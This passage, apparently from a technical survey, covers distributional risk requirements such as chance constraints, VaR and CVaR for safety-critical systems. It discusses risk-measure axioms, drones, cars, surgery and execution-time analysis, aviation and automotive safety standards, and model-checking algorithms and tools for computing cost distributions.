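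Ji and colleagues make the stronger claim that chance constraints are "more general" than requirements on VaR or CVaR. But a requirement on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. VaR is the smallest limit that a run stays within with probability at least α, so VaR_α(X) ≤ c holds exactly when P(X ≤ c) ≥ α. Ummels and Baier prove the equivalent result for quantile queries on MDPs.

A limit on CVaR cannot be written as a finite list of chance constraints. A list equivalent to a CVaR of at most 20 at level 0.99 could not include a constraint that must hold with probability 1, because a distribution can have a few runs beyond any given limit and still have a CVaR below 20 if those runs are rare enough. Every constraint on the list would therefore have to allow some runs beyond its limit. If the costs of those runs increase without bound, so does the CVaR, but the distribution still satisfies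 the whole list.

The claim works better as a description of what Ji and colleagues' method computes. The method approximates the entire distribution function, which can then be used to calculate a VaR or a CVaR or to check a chance constraint.

### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

With so many measures available, one approach is to decide in advance which properties a sensible measure must have. Economists did this for financial risk in the 1990s, and Majumdar and Pavone adapted their work to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit, ρ(X), is the risk. They assume that all costs are in money, and propose six axioms:

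| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A fixed extra fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = k·ρ(X) for k ≥ 0 | If all costs double, so does the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits |
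| Comonotone additivity | ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) if X and Y rise and fall together | There is no discount when one robot cannot offset the other's losses |
| Law invariance | If X and Y have the same distribution, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y) | Only the probabilities of the costs count |

Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. VaR fails subadditivity, and entropic risk satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. Mean plus variance satisfies law invariance and also translation invariance, since adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone make a small mistake in listing it as satisfying law invariance alone.

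To see how VaR fails, suppose that a robot causes damage of 100 with probability 0.008 and otherwise causes none. Its VaR at level 0.99 is 0, so the agency would ask for no deposit. Two robots that fail independently cause at least one accident with probability 0.016, and their joint VaR is 100. An operator could therefore avoid the deposit by registering each robot separately. With CVaR, the deposit is 80 for each robot alone and about 101 for the two together.

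By a theorem from finance, every measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone call these measures distortion risk metrics and recommend them for robots. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "distortion" more broadly and does not require subadditivity, so its distortion measures include VaR. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of tail risk measures, coherent measures are also well regarded in robotics.

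Some of the axioms are less convincing than others. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by saying that doubling all costs merely changes the unit. But real losses can double too, and an owner who can pay for damage of 10,000 may be bankrupt at 20,000. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) reports a similar objection from critics in finance, who argue that a larger position can bring extra risks because it is harder to sell. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. If a humanoid robot's cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target, the two tasks can't be carried out separately to compare the risks. Assuming that all costs are in money also requires a price for injuries, which raises the same difficulty as setting a penalty for an empty battery.

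A more serious objection is that, when a system acts over time, a plan can fail a CVaR limit at the start and yet be certain to meet it later. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two states a robot enters. In one state, the rest of the task always costs 20. In the other, it costs 30 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 3/4. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 20 in both states, so the plan meets a limit of 20 whichever state the robot enters. Before the coin toss, however, the worst half of the distribution consists of 1/8 of all runs at a cost of 30 and 3/8 at a cost of 20, so the CVaR is 22.5, which exceeds the limit.

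A measure that avoids such reversals is time-consistent. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a one-step measure repeatedly, working backward from the last step. In the example, this gives 20 for each state, and then 20 for the coin toss between them. But if a single draw decided the whole cost, with the same probabilities for costs of 30, 20 and 10, the repeated measure would give 22.5. The repeated measure therefore assigns different risks to identical distributions of total cost, which violates law invariance, one of the six axioms.

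A different construction would not remove the conflict. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), a survey, cites a proof that entropic risk is the only convex measure that is law-invariant, time-consistent and relevant (roughly, sensitive to every possible loss). Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, except in its two limiting cases, the mean and the worst case. For total cost over a sequence of steps, the six axioms and time consistency therefore leave essentially only the two extremes that Majumdar and Pavone wanted to avoid. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) studies a weaker form of law invariance that considers how information about the cost arrives as well as the cost's final distribution. Repeated one-step measures are acceptable again under this weaker condition.

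A distributional query, by contrast, depends only on the distribution of total cost, so it is law-invariant and, with CVaR, not time-consistent. An engineer who writes a CVaR requirement for a mission should specify when it applies, because a drone that satisfies it at take-off may violate it once the headwind has started, and one that fails it at take-off may be certain to satisfy it an hour later.

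## Which safety-critical systems need such requirements?

A requirement on the whole distribution takes more work than a limit on the mean. Someone has to choose the level and the limit, and the model checker may run for hours instead of seconds. The extra work is worthwhile if at least one of the following is true:

- One run can cause irreversible harm, such as a death, that no number of good runs makes up for.
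- A hard limit applies to a cost that builds up during a run. Examples are battery charge, time before a deadline, a drug dose and braking distance.
- Some operating conditions, or some groups of people, carry much more of the risk than others.

A chance constraint is usually the natural requirement for a hard limit, but CVaR is better if larger violations do more harm, as with an overdose.

Neither a chance constraint nor a CVaR is enough when the risk varies between operating conditions. The reward distribution mixes all conditions in proportion to how often they occur, so both can hide a bad condition, just as a mean can. On route A, the drone stays within its battery's 20 units on 99.6% of all flights, but on only 96% of flights with a headwind. The requirement "at most 20 units with probability at least 0.99" therefore holds overall but fails for headwind flights. To rule this out, the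 engineer has to apply the requirement to headwind flights separately.

### Where a simpler requirement is enough

If the harm is a yes-or-no event that the model represents as a state, such as a collision, the ordinary query `P=? [ F "crash" ]` returns its probability, and no cost distribution is necessary. A limit on a peak value doesn't require one either. To check whether a robot arm ever presses too hard, the engineer labels every state in which the force is excessive and computes the probability of reaching one.

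The mean is still enough for energy bills, throughput and wear on parts, where harm is proportional to cost.

A design change can remove the need for a distributional requirement. Suppose the drone on route B gave up after three failed docking attempts and used 2 units to land in a safe field beside the station. It would never use more than 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 units, so it could not run out of energy. The engineer would only have to check the probability of landing in the field, which is a reachability probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%.

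### Drones, cars and robots

A delivery drone over a city meets all three conditions. Its battery is a hard limit, a crash can kill someone, and the danger is greatest on windy days and for people who live under the route. The usual precaution is an energy reserve, but setting it as a percentage of mean energy use can be misleading. With a 20-unit battery, the drone has 53% more energy than it needs on average for route A and 38% more for route B, yet it is 2.7 times as likely to run out on route A. An operator should therefore base the reserve on the upper tail of energy use.

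In automated driving, for example, braking distance needs a hard limit. A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this is 25 metres on a dry road with a = 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road with a = 4 m/s². If one stop in ten is on a wet road, the mean is 27.5 metres. Suppose the car's sensors detect an obstacle 40 metres ahead and the car brakes immediately. The mean is well below 40 metres, and the car even meets the requirement "at most 40 metres with probability at least 0.9", but it can't stop in time on a wet road. If the engineer applies the 40-metre limit to wet roads separately, the car has to slow to about 64 km/h on them and can then stop in time. Journey time and electricity use, however, need only a limit on the mean.

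The requirements for mobile robots vary more with the task. A warehouse robot with an empty battery stops in the aisle until someone collects it, so its energy use needs only a limit on the mean. Its collisions need only a reachability probability. If the same robot carries blood samples that spoil after an hour in a hospital, its delivery time needs a chance constraint.

In surgery, the appropriate requirement depends on how the injury occurs. Injury from force on tissue depends on the peak force, so reachability is enough. Heat from a cutting tool and radiation dose both accumulate, and each has a limit beyond which the damage is permanent. Risk also differs between patients. Suppose a robotic procedure injures one patient in 1,000, and 80% of the injuries occur among the 5% of patients with fragile blood vessels. Their risk is 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 0.016, or about one in 60, while everyone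 else's is about one in 4,750. The overall rate is therefore wrong for both groups. If a scan can identify fragile vessels before the operation, setting a requirement for each group is also practical.

### Real-time software and execution time

Control software has to finish by a deadline every time it runs, so its mean execution time is of little use for verifying it. A flight controller, for example, might read its sensors and adjust the motors every 10 milliseconds, and a correct command that arrives too late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

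Engineers traditionally look for the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time the program can take to run. Execution time varies with the input, which determines the path through the code, and with the state of the hardware, such as which data are already in the processor's fast cache memory. Static analysis calculates an upper limit on the WCET from the program and a model of the processor. For a complex processor, an accurate model may not exist, or the limit may be far longer than any run actually takes.

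Probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET) replaces the single number with an exceedance curve. For every time t, the curve gives an upper bound on the probability that one execution takes longer than t. An engineer who allows an overrun probability of 10⁻⁹ finds the time at which the curve falls to 10⁻⁹ and uses it as the program's time budget. If execution time is treated as the cost, this budget is an upper bound on the VaR at level 1 − 10⁻⁹.

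The pWCET curve must be valid for every way the software may run, not just for the usual mixture. Suppose a controller exceeds 8 milliseconds with probability 10⁻⁶ during landing and 10⁻¹⁰ during cruise, and 1% of executions occur during landing. The probability over all executions is about 10⁻⁸, but the pWCET curve must be at least 10⁻⁶ at 8 milliseconds because that is the risk during landing. For every execution time, the curve is at least as high as the exceedance probability in each mode, so it stochastically dominates the execution-time distribution of every mode. A pWCET requirement therefore already accounts for differences in risk between modes, provided the engineer has considered all of them.

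Engineers often estimate the curve from measurements. They run the program many thousands of times on the real hardware, divide the results into blocks of, say, 100 executions, and keep the longest time in each block. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, predicts what kind of distribution these maxima approximately follow. The engineers fit a distribution of this kind to the maxima and extend it to times longer than any they measured.

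For example, suppose the fitted curve is 10⁻³ at 5 milliseconds and falls by a factor of ten every 0.5 milliseconds after that. At 10 milliseconds, it is 10⁻¹³. A program that runs every 10 milliseconds runs 360,000 times an hour, so the expected number of missed deadlines is at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. However, 100,000 measurements provide direct evidence only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁵, and the rest is extrapolation. If the curve instead takes 0.55 milliseconds to fall by a factor of ten, the expected number of missed deadlines is eight times as high.

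The method also assumes that the measured executions behave like independent draws from one distribution, or nearly so, and that the tests cover the conditions of real use. If no test triggers a slow path through the code, the data will not include that path, however good the fit is.

A pWCET curve describes one execution at a time, but harm may depend on several in a row. Many controllers can safely repeat the last command once but would lose control after, say, five consecutive late results. If executions are late independently with probability 10⁻³, five particular executions in a row are all late with probability 10⁻¹⁵. But if a busy memory bus slows every execution for a tenth of a second, five in a row may be almost as likely as one. To check this requirement, the engineer needs a Markov chain that includes the state of the bus, and needs to compute only the probability of reaching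 five consecutive late results.

### An acceptable average with one dangerous condition

Safety standards usually limit how often something fails, rather than an accumulated cost. Such a limit can also hide uneven risk. Suppose that an automated vehicle may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour on average, and that its failure rates are as follows:

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Dangerous failures per hour | Contribution to the average |
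|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.00 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All other driving | 98% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.98 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 100% | | 8.98 × 10⁻⁸ |

The vehicle's overall rate of dangerous failures is 10% below the limit. But 89% of these failures occur in the 2% of hours when it drives in rain at night. In those hours, its failure rate is 40 times the limit and 400 times its rate at other times. Risk also varies between people. Someone who works night shifts in a rainy city and spends 20% of their driving hours in these conditions faces an average of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, eight times the limit.

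A chance constraint on all trips taken together would not reveal this, because if each trip lasts an hour, the requirement "no dangerous failure with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁷" also holds. The engineer has to calculate the failure rate in each condition and limit either every rate or the distribution of the rates. The CVaR at level 0.98 is here the mean rate over the most dangerous 2% of hours. Its value of 4 × 10⁻⁶ shows the problem.

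However, it is not obvious how finely to divide the conditions. Rain at night is more dangerous with a dirty sensor, and more dangerous still with worn brakes as well. Any system fails in some condition if the conditions are narrow enough, because one of them could cover only the hour of an accident, when failure is certain. A reasonable approach is to treat a condition separately if an operator can recognise it in time to stop or slow down, or if the same people face it repeatedly. Rain at night meets both criteria.

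### What the current standards measure

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. It uses averages for every type of function. Engineers use the average probability of dangerous failure on demand to assess functions that rarely have to act, and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) to assess those that act often or continuously, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for the process industries, sets the boundary between rare and frequent at one demand per year, according to NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025) is a draft of one part of the next edition.

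Averaging over time has a modest effect here. If a safety device can fail without anyone noticing, the probability that it has failed grows from zero after each inspection to a maximum just before the next. With a small, constant failure rate, the maximum is twice the average. If two such devices would both have to fail, the maximum probability that both have failed is three times the average. These factors are small compared with the factor of 400 in the driving example.

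ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has a metric for random hardware failures. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) quotes its definition as the "average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item" and says reliability engineers had not commonly used this quantity. Suppose a car has two unrepaired redundant parts, each with 10⁻⁶ failures per hour over a 10,000-hour life. The probability that both fail is about (10⁻²)² = 10⁻⁴, so the average is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The rate is twice that by the end of the car's life, and the last tenth of its life accounts for 19% of the risk.

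A more important limitation is that the metric covers only hardware failures. A car can have an excellent hardware failure rate and still be unable to stop in time on a wet road, even when every part works as designed. The hazard analysis in part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) does consider driving situations, but it rates hazards partly by how often the situation arises, so a rare situation can lead to less strict requirements. That is sensible for limiting the total number of accidents, but it does not protect the people who are often in that situation. This second edition is still current, although ISO lists it for revision.

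### Average and specific risk in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also starts from an average, but it restricts what manufacturers may average over. Its guidance for large airplanes is advisory circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 version. The circular describes one accepted way to comply with the regulation, and manufacturers may propose others.

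The circular limits the average probability per flight hour of each failure condition according to its severity. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition, which would kill several people. It is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. The average is the number of times the condition is likely to occur over the entire life of all airplanes of that type, divided by their total flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the strictest limit comes from an overall objective of fewer than one accident caused by systems in 10 million hours. If an airplane has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour.

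The average risk over the life of a fleet could be low even if the risk on some flights is high. Engineers call the risk on a particular flight, given its conditions, specific risk, and several of the circular's provisions limit it. The simplest is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

A second provision applies to failures that matter only during part of a flight, such as landing. For these, the FAA tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, not by the average flight length. Suppose that a catastrophic landing failure has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight and that the average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by one hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is too high even with the factor of three that the circular allows for imprecise data. Dividing by ten would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would seem to meet the limit.

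The circular also restricts averaging over the weather. If an airplane is designed to land in very low visibility, the manufacturer should usually assume that low visibility occurs with probability 1. The same rule would treat rain at night as certain for the automated vehicle. The vehicle's failure rate would then be 4 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁷. The circular still allows some averaging over the environment, because an appendix lists probabilities that manufacturers may use for other conditions.

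The circular treats hidden failures in the most detail. In its example, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed over many flights. If the hidden failure is present with probability 1/1,000 and the other occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the average catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly at the limit. Almost all of the risk falls on one flight in 1,000, and on those flights it is 1,000 times the average. If the hidden failure is present on one flight in 10,000 and the other has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the average is the same, but the affected flights are ten times as dangerous. A limit on the average alone would allow even a rate of 10⁻² per hour on one flight in ten million. The regulation therefore also limits the probability of the hidden failure and the risk that remains once it is present. Passengers cannot recognise these flights in advance, so a rule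 that separated only recognisable conditions would miss them.

Even the average risk can be calculated wrongly if flights vary in length. Suppose 90% of flights last one hour and 10% last eleven, so the mean is two hours. If a slow leak becomes dangerous only after five hours, a calculation based on the mean length gives a risk of zero, although one flight in ten is long enough for the leak to become dangerous. The FAA mentions fluid leaks as an example of this problem and requires a better model when it occurs.

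These provisions limit risk under particular conditions without using VaR or CVaR. They are also easier to apply than a requirement on a whole distribution, because each needs only a few failure probabilities. But they apply only to the conditions someone has thought to list, such as low visibility or a hidden failure.

### The new rules for automated driving

The most recent rules contain even fewer numbers. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor them in use. UN News (2026) adds that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

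The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the draft set no single performance metric that every vehicle had to meet. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted it likewise told a UN meeting that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

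A safety case can therefore include a chance constraint on braking distance or a separate failure rate for rain at night, but it can also rely on an average. Assessors have the same choice when they compare a vehicle with a human driver. A vehicle could match a competent driver's average accident rate by being much safer on motorways and much more dangerous in rain at night. It would fail if assessors made the comparison separately in each condition.

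National authorities may still set more specific criteria. Each country that has signed the underlying agreement decides whether to incorporate all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with additional and more detailed provisions.

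### Use on real systems

The published examples of distributional model checking are benchmarks. The models that Elsayed-Aly and colleagues released include a betting game, a search for treasure in the deep sea and an unmanned aircraft, as well as the grid robot and the drone with a battery. They adapted most of these from earlier papers and took their Markov chains from PRISM's standard benchmark collection. No manufacturer built any of these models to certify a product. The benchmarks can show that the algorithms work and how long they take, but they provide no evidence that a distributional check would find a danger that an ordinary safety assessment had missed.

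Measurement-based execution-time analysis is closer to practice, because it runs the real program on the real processor. It also covers less, because it measures only time, over one short execution. A drone's energy use over a whole flight depends on wind, routes and repeated docking attempts, and no test bench reproduces all of these.

Safety engineers are already familiar with Markov models. The FAA lists Markov analysis among the methods for safety assessments, and ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) explains how to use Markov models to calculate PFH for machine controls. An engineer who already has such a model could run distributional queries on it, but a model built to calculate a failure rate normally records only which components have failed. To calculate the probability that a drone needs more than 20 units of energy, the engineer would have to add the energy used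 in each step and the probabilities of different winds.

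## How is the distribution computed when the system's behaviour is fixed?

If a model includes the energy used in each step, a model checker can compute the whole distribution of total energy, provided that the model is a Markov chain or becomes one when the engineer fixes a policy. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues give an algorithm for such chains that requires every cost to be a whole number. A modeller with costs such as 0.25 therefore has to use a smaller unit, and costs that vary continuously need other methods. The algorithm stores a probability for each combination of state and cost so far, whereas computing the mean requires only one number per state.

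### Tracking the task and finding dead ends

The drone has completed its task when it reaches the state "docked", so the model needs no extra record of its progress. In one of the benchmarks, however, an unmanned aircraft has to visit three waypoints in any order, so its current position doesn't show whether it has finished. The automaton for this task needs eight states, one for each set of waypoints the aircraft may already have visited. The model checker combines the automaton with the model into a larger chain, whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. This chain has up to eight times as many states as the original model, and the task is to reach one of its target states.

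Next, the algorithm searches for groups of states that contain no target and that the system can never leave. A run that enters such a group never completes its task, so its cost is infinite. For example, if the docking port jams permanently on one flight in 10,000, the algorithm assigns a probability of 0.0001 to infinite cost and still computes the distribution for the other flights. Without this search, the calculation might never end, because the jammed flights would always count as unfinished.

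### Pushing probability forward

The calculation assigns probabilities to pairs, each made up of a state and the cost so far. It starts with a probability of 1 on the initial state with a cost of 0. In each round, the algorithm takes every pair whose state is not a target, divides its probability among the possible next states, and adds the cost of the step to the cost so far. If several pairs lead to the same state with the same cost, it adds their probabilities. Pairs in a target state stay as they are.

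On route A, the first round is the flight to the station. Each later round is one docking attempt, which uses 2 units and succeeds with probability 0.8.

| Docking attempts | Still at the station (units: probability) | Docked in this round (units: probability) | Unfinished probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10: 0.9; 16: 0.1 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 12: 0.18; 18: 0.02 | 12: 0.72; 18: 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14: 0.036; 20: 0.004 | 14: 0.144; 20: 0.016 | 0.04 |
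| 3 | 16: 0.0072; 22: 0.0008 | 16: 0.0288; 22: 0.0032 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 18: 0.00144; 24: 0.00016 | 18: 0.00576; 24: 0.00064 | 0.0016 |

A total of 18 units occurs in two ways. Either the drone meets a headwind and docks at the first attempt, or it flies in calm air and docks at the fourth. The two probabilities add up to 0.08576. Continuing in this way gives the full distribution for route A:

| Total energy | Probability |
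|---|---|
| 12 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.144 |
| 16 | 0.0288 |
| 18 | 0.08576 |
| 20 | 0.017152 |
| 22 | 0.0034304 |

Each later probability is one-fifth of the one before. The distribution has a second peak at 18 units, where the headwind flights begin.

Docking can fail any number of times, so there is no largest total, and the algorithm has to stop somewhere. It stops when the unfinished probability, meaning the probability of runs that have neither reached the target nor got stuck, is at most a chosen number ε. For ε = 0.00001, seven docking attempts are not quite enough, because 0.2⁷ is 0.0000128. Eight are enough, because 0.2⁸ is 0.00000256. (Anyone implementing the method should calculate the unfinished probability directly. The pseudocode in the paper subtracts all stuck runs from a total that already excludes those from earlier rounds, so it can stop too early.)

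Making ε much smaller often takes only a little more work. The drone, for example, needs 13 attempts for ε = 10⁻⁹. How quickly runs finish matters more. If each attempt succeeded with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, even ε = 10⁻⁵ would take 110 attempts.

### How large the error can be

When the algorithm stops, it records each unfinished run at the cost it has reached so far. Finished runs are already recorded at their correct cost, so only unfinished runs can be recorded at the wrong one, and their total probability is at most ε. The computed probability of any cost or range of costs is therefore within ε of the true value.

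Elsayed-Aly and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the computed probability of a cost is never too low. The drone is a counterexample. Calm-air flights that have not docked after eight attempts have used 26 units and will need at least 28 in total, but the algorithm counts them as 26. It therefore computes the probability of using exactly 28 units as 0.0000256, when the true value is 0.0000274.

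Costs are never negative, so an unfinished run always ends at or above its recorded cost. The computed probability of exceeding a limit, such as the battery's capacity, is therefore never too high, and the true probability is at most ε higher. An engineer should add ε to the result before comparing it with the requirement. Showing that an exceedance probability is below 10⁻⁹ requires ε to be below 10⁻⁹.

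Sometimes no correction is necessary. After six docking attempts, every unfinished flight has used at least 22 units, which is more than the battery's capacity. From then on, the computed probability of exceeding 20 units is exactly 0.004288, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

The error in the mean can be large even when ε is small, because an unfinished run may still incur a very high cost. We calculate this error by multiplying the probability of each unfinished pair by the mean remaining cost from its state, which we get by solving the usual linear equations, and adding the results. For the drone, the error is 0.00000256 × 2.5, or 0.0000064 units. The computed CVaR at level α can be too low by at most this error divided by 1 − α, which is 0.00064 units at level 0.99.

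### From the distribution to a risk measure

We then find VaR by adding probabilities from the lowest cost upward until the sum reaches the required level. For CVaR, we work down from the highest cost until we have the worst share of runs, which is 1% at level 0.99, and take their mean cost. At that level, route A has a VaR of 20 units and a CVaR of 21.07 units, the same as before.

The same distribution gives these measures at any level and the probability of exceeding any limit. If a regulator later asks for level 0.999 instead of 0.99, the engineer has to repeat the calculation only if ε was too large.

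However, the distribution does not show which conditions caused which costs. On route A, the algorithm merges headwind and calm-air flights once they reach the same state with the same cost. To check the battery requirement for headwind flights alone, the engineer has to run a second calculation starting from the headwind state, or keep the wind in the state throughout.

### Why the spread of costs matters more than the number of states

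Elsayed-Aly and colleagues took 9 seconds to compute the distribution for one benchmark, a 12-million-state chain modelling a protocol in which several processes elect a leader. The calculation for the robot on the 150-by-150 grid took 1,838 seconds, even with only 23,000 states and a fairly coarse ε of 0.001.

The difference comes from the range of costs. In the leader-election model, a range of 0 to 20 is enough to represent the distribution, so each state can occur with only a few different costs. The grid robot takes about 403 time units on average, and the paper uses a range of up to 600. Because obstacles delay the robot by varying amounts, it can be on the same square at many different times. With 23,000 states and 600 possible costs, there could be almost 14 million state-cost pairs, and the algorithm may have to update many of them in each of several hundred rounds.

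The number of transitions also affects how long the calculation takes. The largest version of another benchmark, Herman's protocol for a ring of processes, has about 130,000 states but 130 million transitions, roughly 1,000 per state. The calculation took 2,369 seconds, even though the costs cover a range of only about 140.

### Working backward from the goal

A different method starts from the goal and calculates, for each state, the probability of finishing within a given budget. Let D(c) be the probability that the drone can dock with c units of energy once it has reached the station. An attempt costs 2 units, so D(0) = 0, and for larger even budgets

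D(c) = 0.8 + 0.2 · D(c − 2).

This gives D(2) = 0.8, D(4) = 0.96, D(6) = 0.992, D(8) = 0.9984 and D(10) = 0.99968. A drone on route A with a full battery reaches the station with 10 units left in calm air or 4 in a headwind. It therefore docks within its 20 units with probability 0.9 × 0.99968 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.995712, the same value as before.

The traditional way to handle a budget is to unfold the model by copying each state for every possible cost so far. Memory use grows in proportion to the budget, and the model checker often runs out of memory. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) describes three algorithms that avoid unfolding. The result for each budget depends on results for smaller budgets, so the algorithms work through the budgets in increasing order, on a state space no larger than the one used to compute the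 mean.

Steps that cost nothing leave the budget unchanged, so the equations for one budget depend on each other. The first algorithm repeats the calculation for that budget until the values converge. The other two transform the model beforehand so that every remaining step costs 1 unit.

To answer a query about a budget of 20, all three algorithms calculate the probabilities for budgets from 0 to 20. Hahn and Hartmanns therefore say that the distribution function comes "at no overhead". It adds none to a single query about the largest budget, but it does take more computation than the mean, because the algorithms have to go through every budget.

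For a Markov chain, these probabilities all belong to the same distribution. The algorithms also work on MDPs, but the best policy for an MDP can change with the budget, so the results may not describe any single policy.

### The worst case

Both methods are hopelessly slow on some chains, because a short model can contain very large numbers. For example, a mission might have 40 stages, each with a 50% chance of a delay. If every delay is a whole number of minutes up to 10, there are at most 401 possible totals. But if the delays double at each stage (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), every combination of delays has a different total, which makes 2⁴⁰ totals, or about a trillion. The model is hardly any longer, because even the largest delay has only 12 digits. Each additional stage doubles the number of totals but adds little to the model's length.

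Both methods run in time polynomial in the numerical value of the budget. That value can be exponential in the length of the input, which is the standard measure of input size in complexity theory, so both methods take exponential time in the worst case.

A simple formula gives the probability of staying within the budget when the delays double at each stage, but nobody knows an efficient method for arbitrary delays. In the general case, the probability is the fraction of all subsets of the delays that sum to no more than the budget. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* uses this counting problem to prove that computing the probability is PP-hard even for chains without cycles.

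Finding a VaR is not much harder than checking one budget. The same paper gives a formula for a budget that is certain to be large enough, and a binary search below it halves the range with each check. For route A at level 0.99, the formula gives 221,104 units, about 11,000 times the actual VaR of 20, but the search still needs at most 18 checks.

Cycles add a further difficulty, because a run can go round a loop a trillion times before it uses up a budget of a trillion. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016) show in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* that the problem is still in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes built up from PP. Researchers believe this hierarchy is smaller than the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

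The proof uses the fact that a run's cost and probability depend only on how often it takes each transition. Runs with the same counts can therefore be grouped, and a formula from graph theory gives the number in each group. The result makes it unlikely that the budget problem is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, but it does not lead to a fast algorithm.

An engineer can usually avoid these extremes by choosing a coarse unit, as long as all costs are rounded up. Suppose a headwind flight uses 16.1 units. After two docking attempts, the drone has used 20.1 units, slightly more than the battery holds, so the true exceedance probability on route A is 0.0203. If the engineer rounds 16.1 down to 16, the model gives 0.0043, about a fifth of the true value. Rounding up to 17 gives the correct 0.0203. Rounding up can make the exceedance probability too high but never too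 low, so it is safe for checking a limit.

### What PRISM and Storm support

The standard version of PRISM does not appear to include distributional queries. PRISM 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026, expands support for total and discounted rewards, but its list of main changes does not include variance, VaR or CVaR. *Reward-based properties*, the PRISM manual page for the R operator, defines the result of every R query as an expected value, including queries about co-safe tasks. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues built their distributional queries into a research prototype that extends PRISM's Java engine, and they offer the code as a separate download.

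PRISM users can still obtain the distribution by adding an energy counter to the state. For the drone, the query `P=? [ F ("docked" & energy<=20) ]` would then return 0.995712. Repeating the query with other limits gives the rest of the distribution function.

Tool developers have given more attention to quantiles, and therefore to VaR. In *Advances in probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, Klein, Baier and colleagues (2018) extended PRISM to compute quantiles for MDPs and continuous-time Markov chains.

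Storm accepts a limit on accumulated reward directly, so users don't need to add a counter. *Properties*, the guide to Storm's query language, also covers expected rewards and trade-offs between several objectives, but not variance or CVaR. Storm's source code includes a component for quantile queries. Hahn and Hartmanns implemented their algorithms in mcsta, which is part of the Modest Toolset.

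With Storm or mcsta, an engineer can therefore compute the distribution function up to a chosen limit and calculate the variance or CVaR in a short script. The script also has to account for runs above that limit. If it leaves them out, both measures can be too low, and the result may not reflect a rare run with a very high cost.

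## What can be proved when costs are continuous?

The exact method for Markov chains is manageable because many runs reach the same state at the same cost and can be merged. With real-valued costs, such matches are rare. Suppose a mission has 100 steps, and each step costs one of ten amounts. If the amounts are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the total is a whole number from 100 to 1,000, so it can take at most 901 values. If they are ten real numbers with no common unit, runs that use the amounts a different number of times can have different totals, and more than 4 trillion totals are possible.

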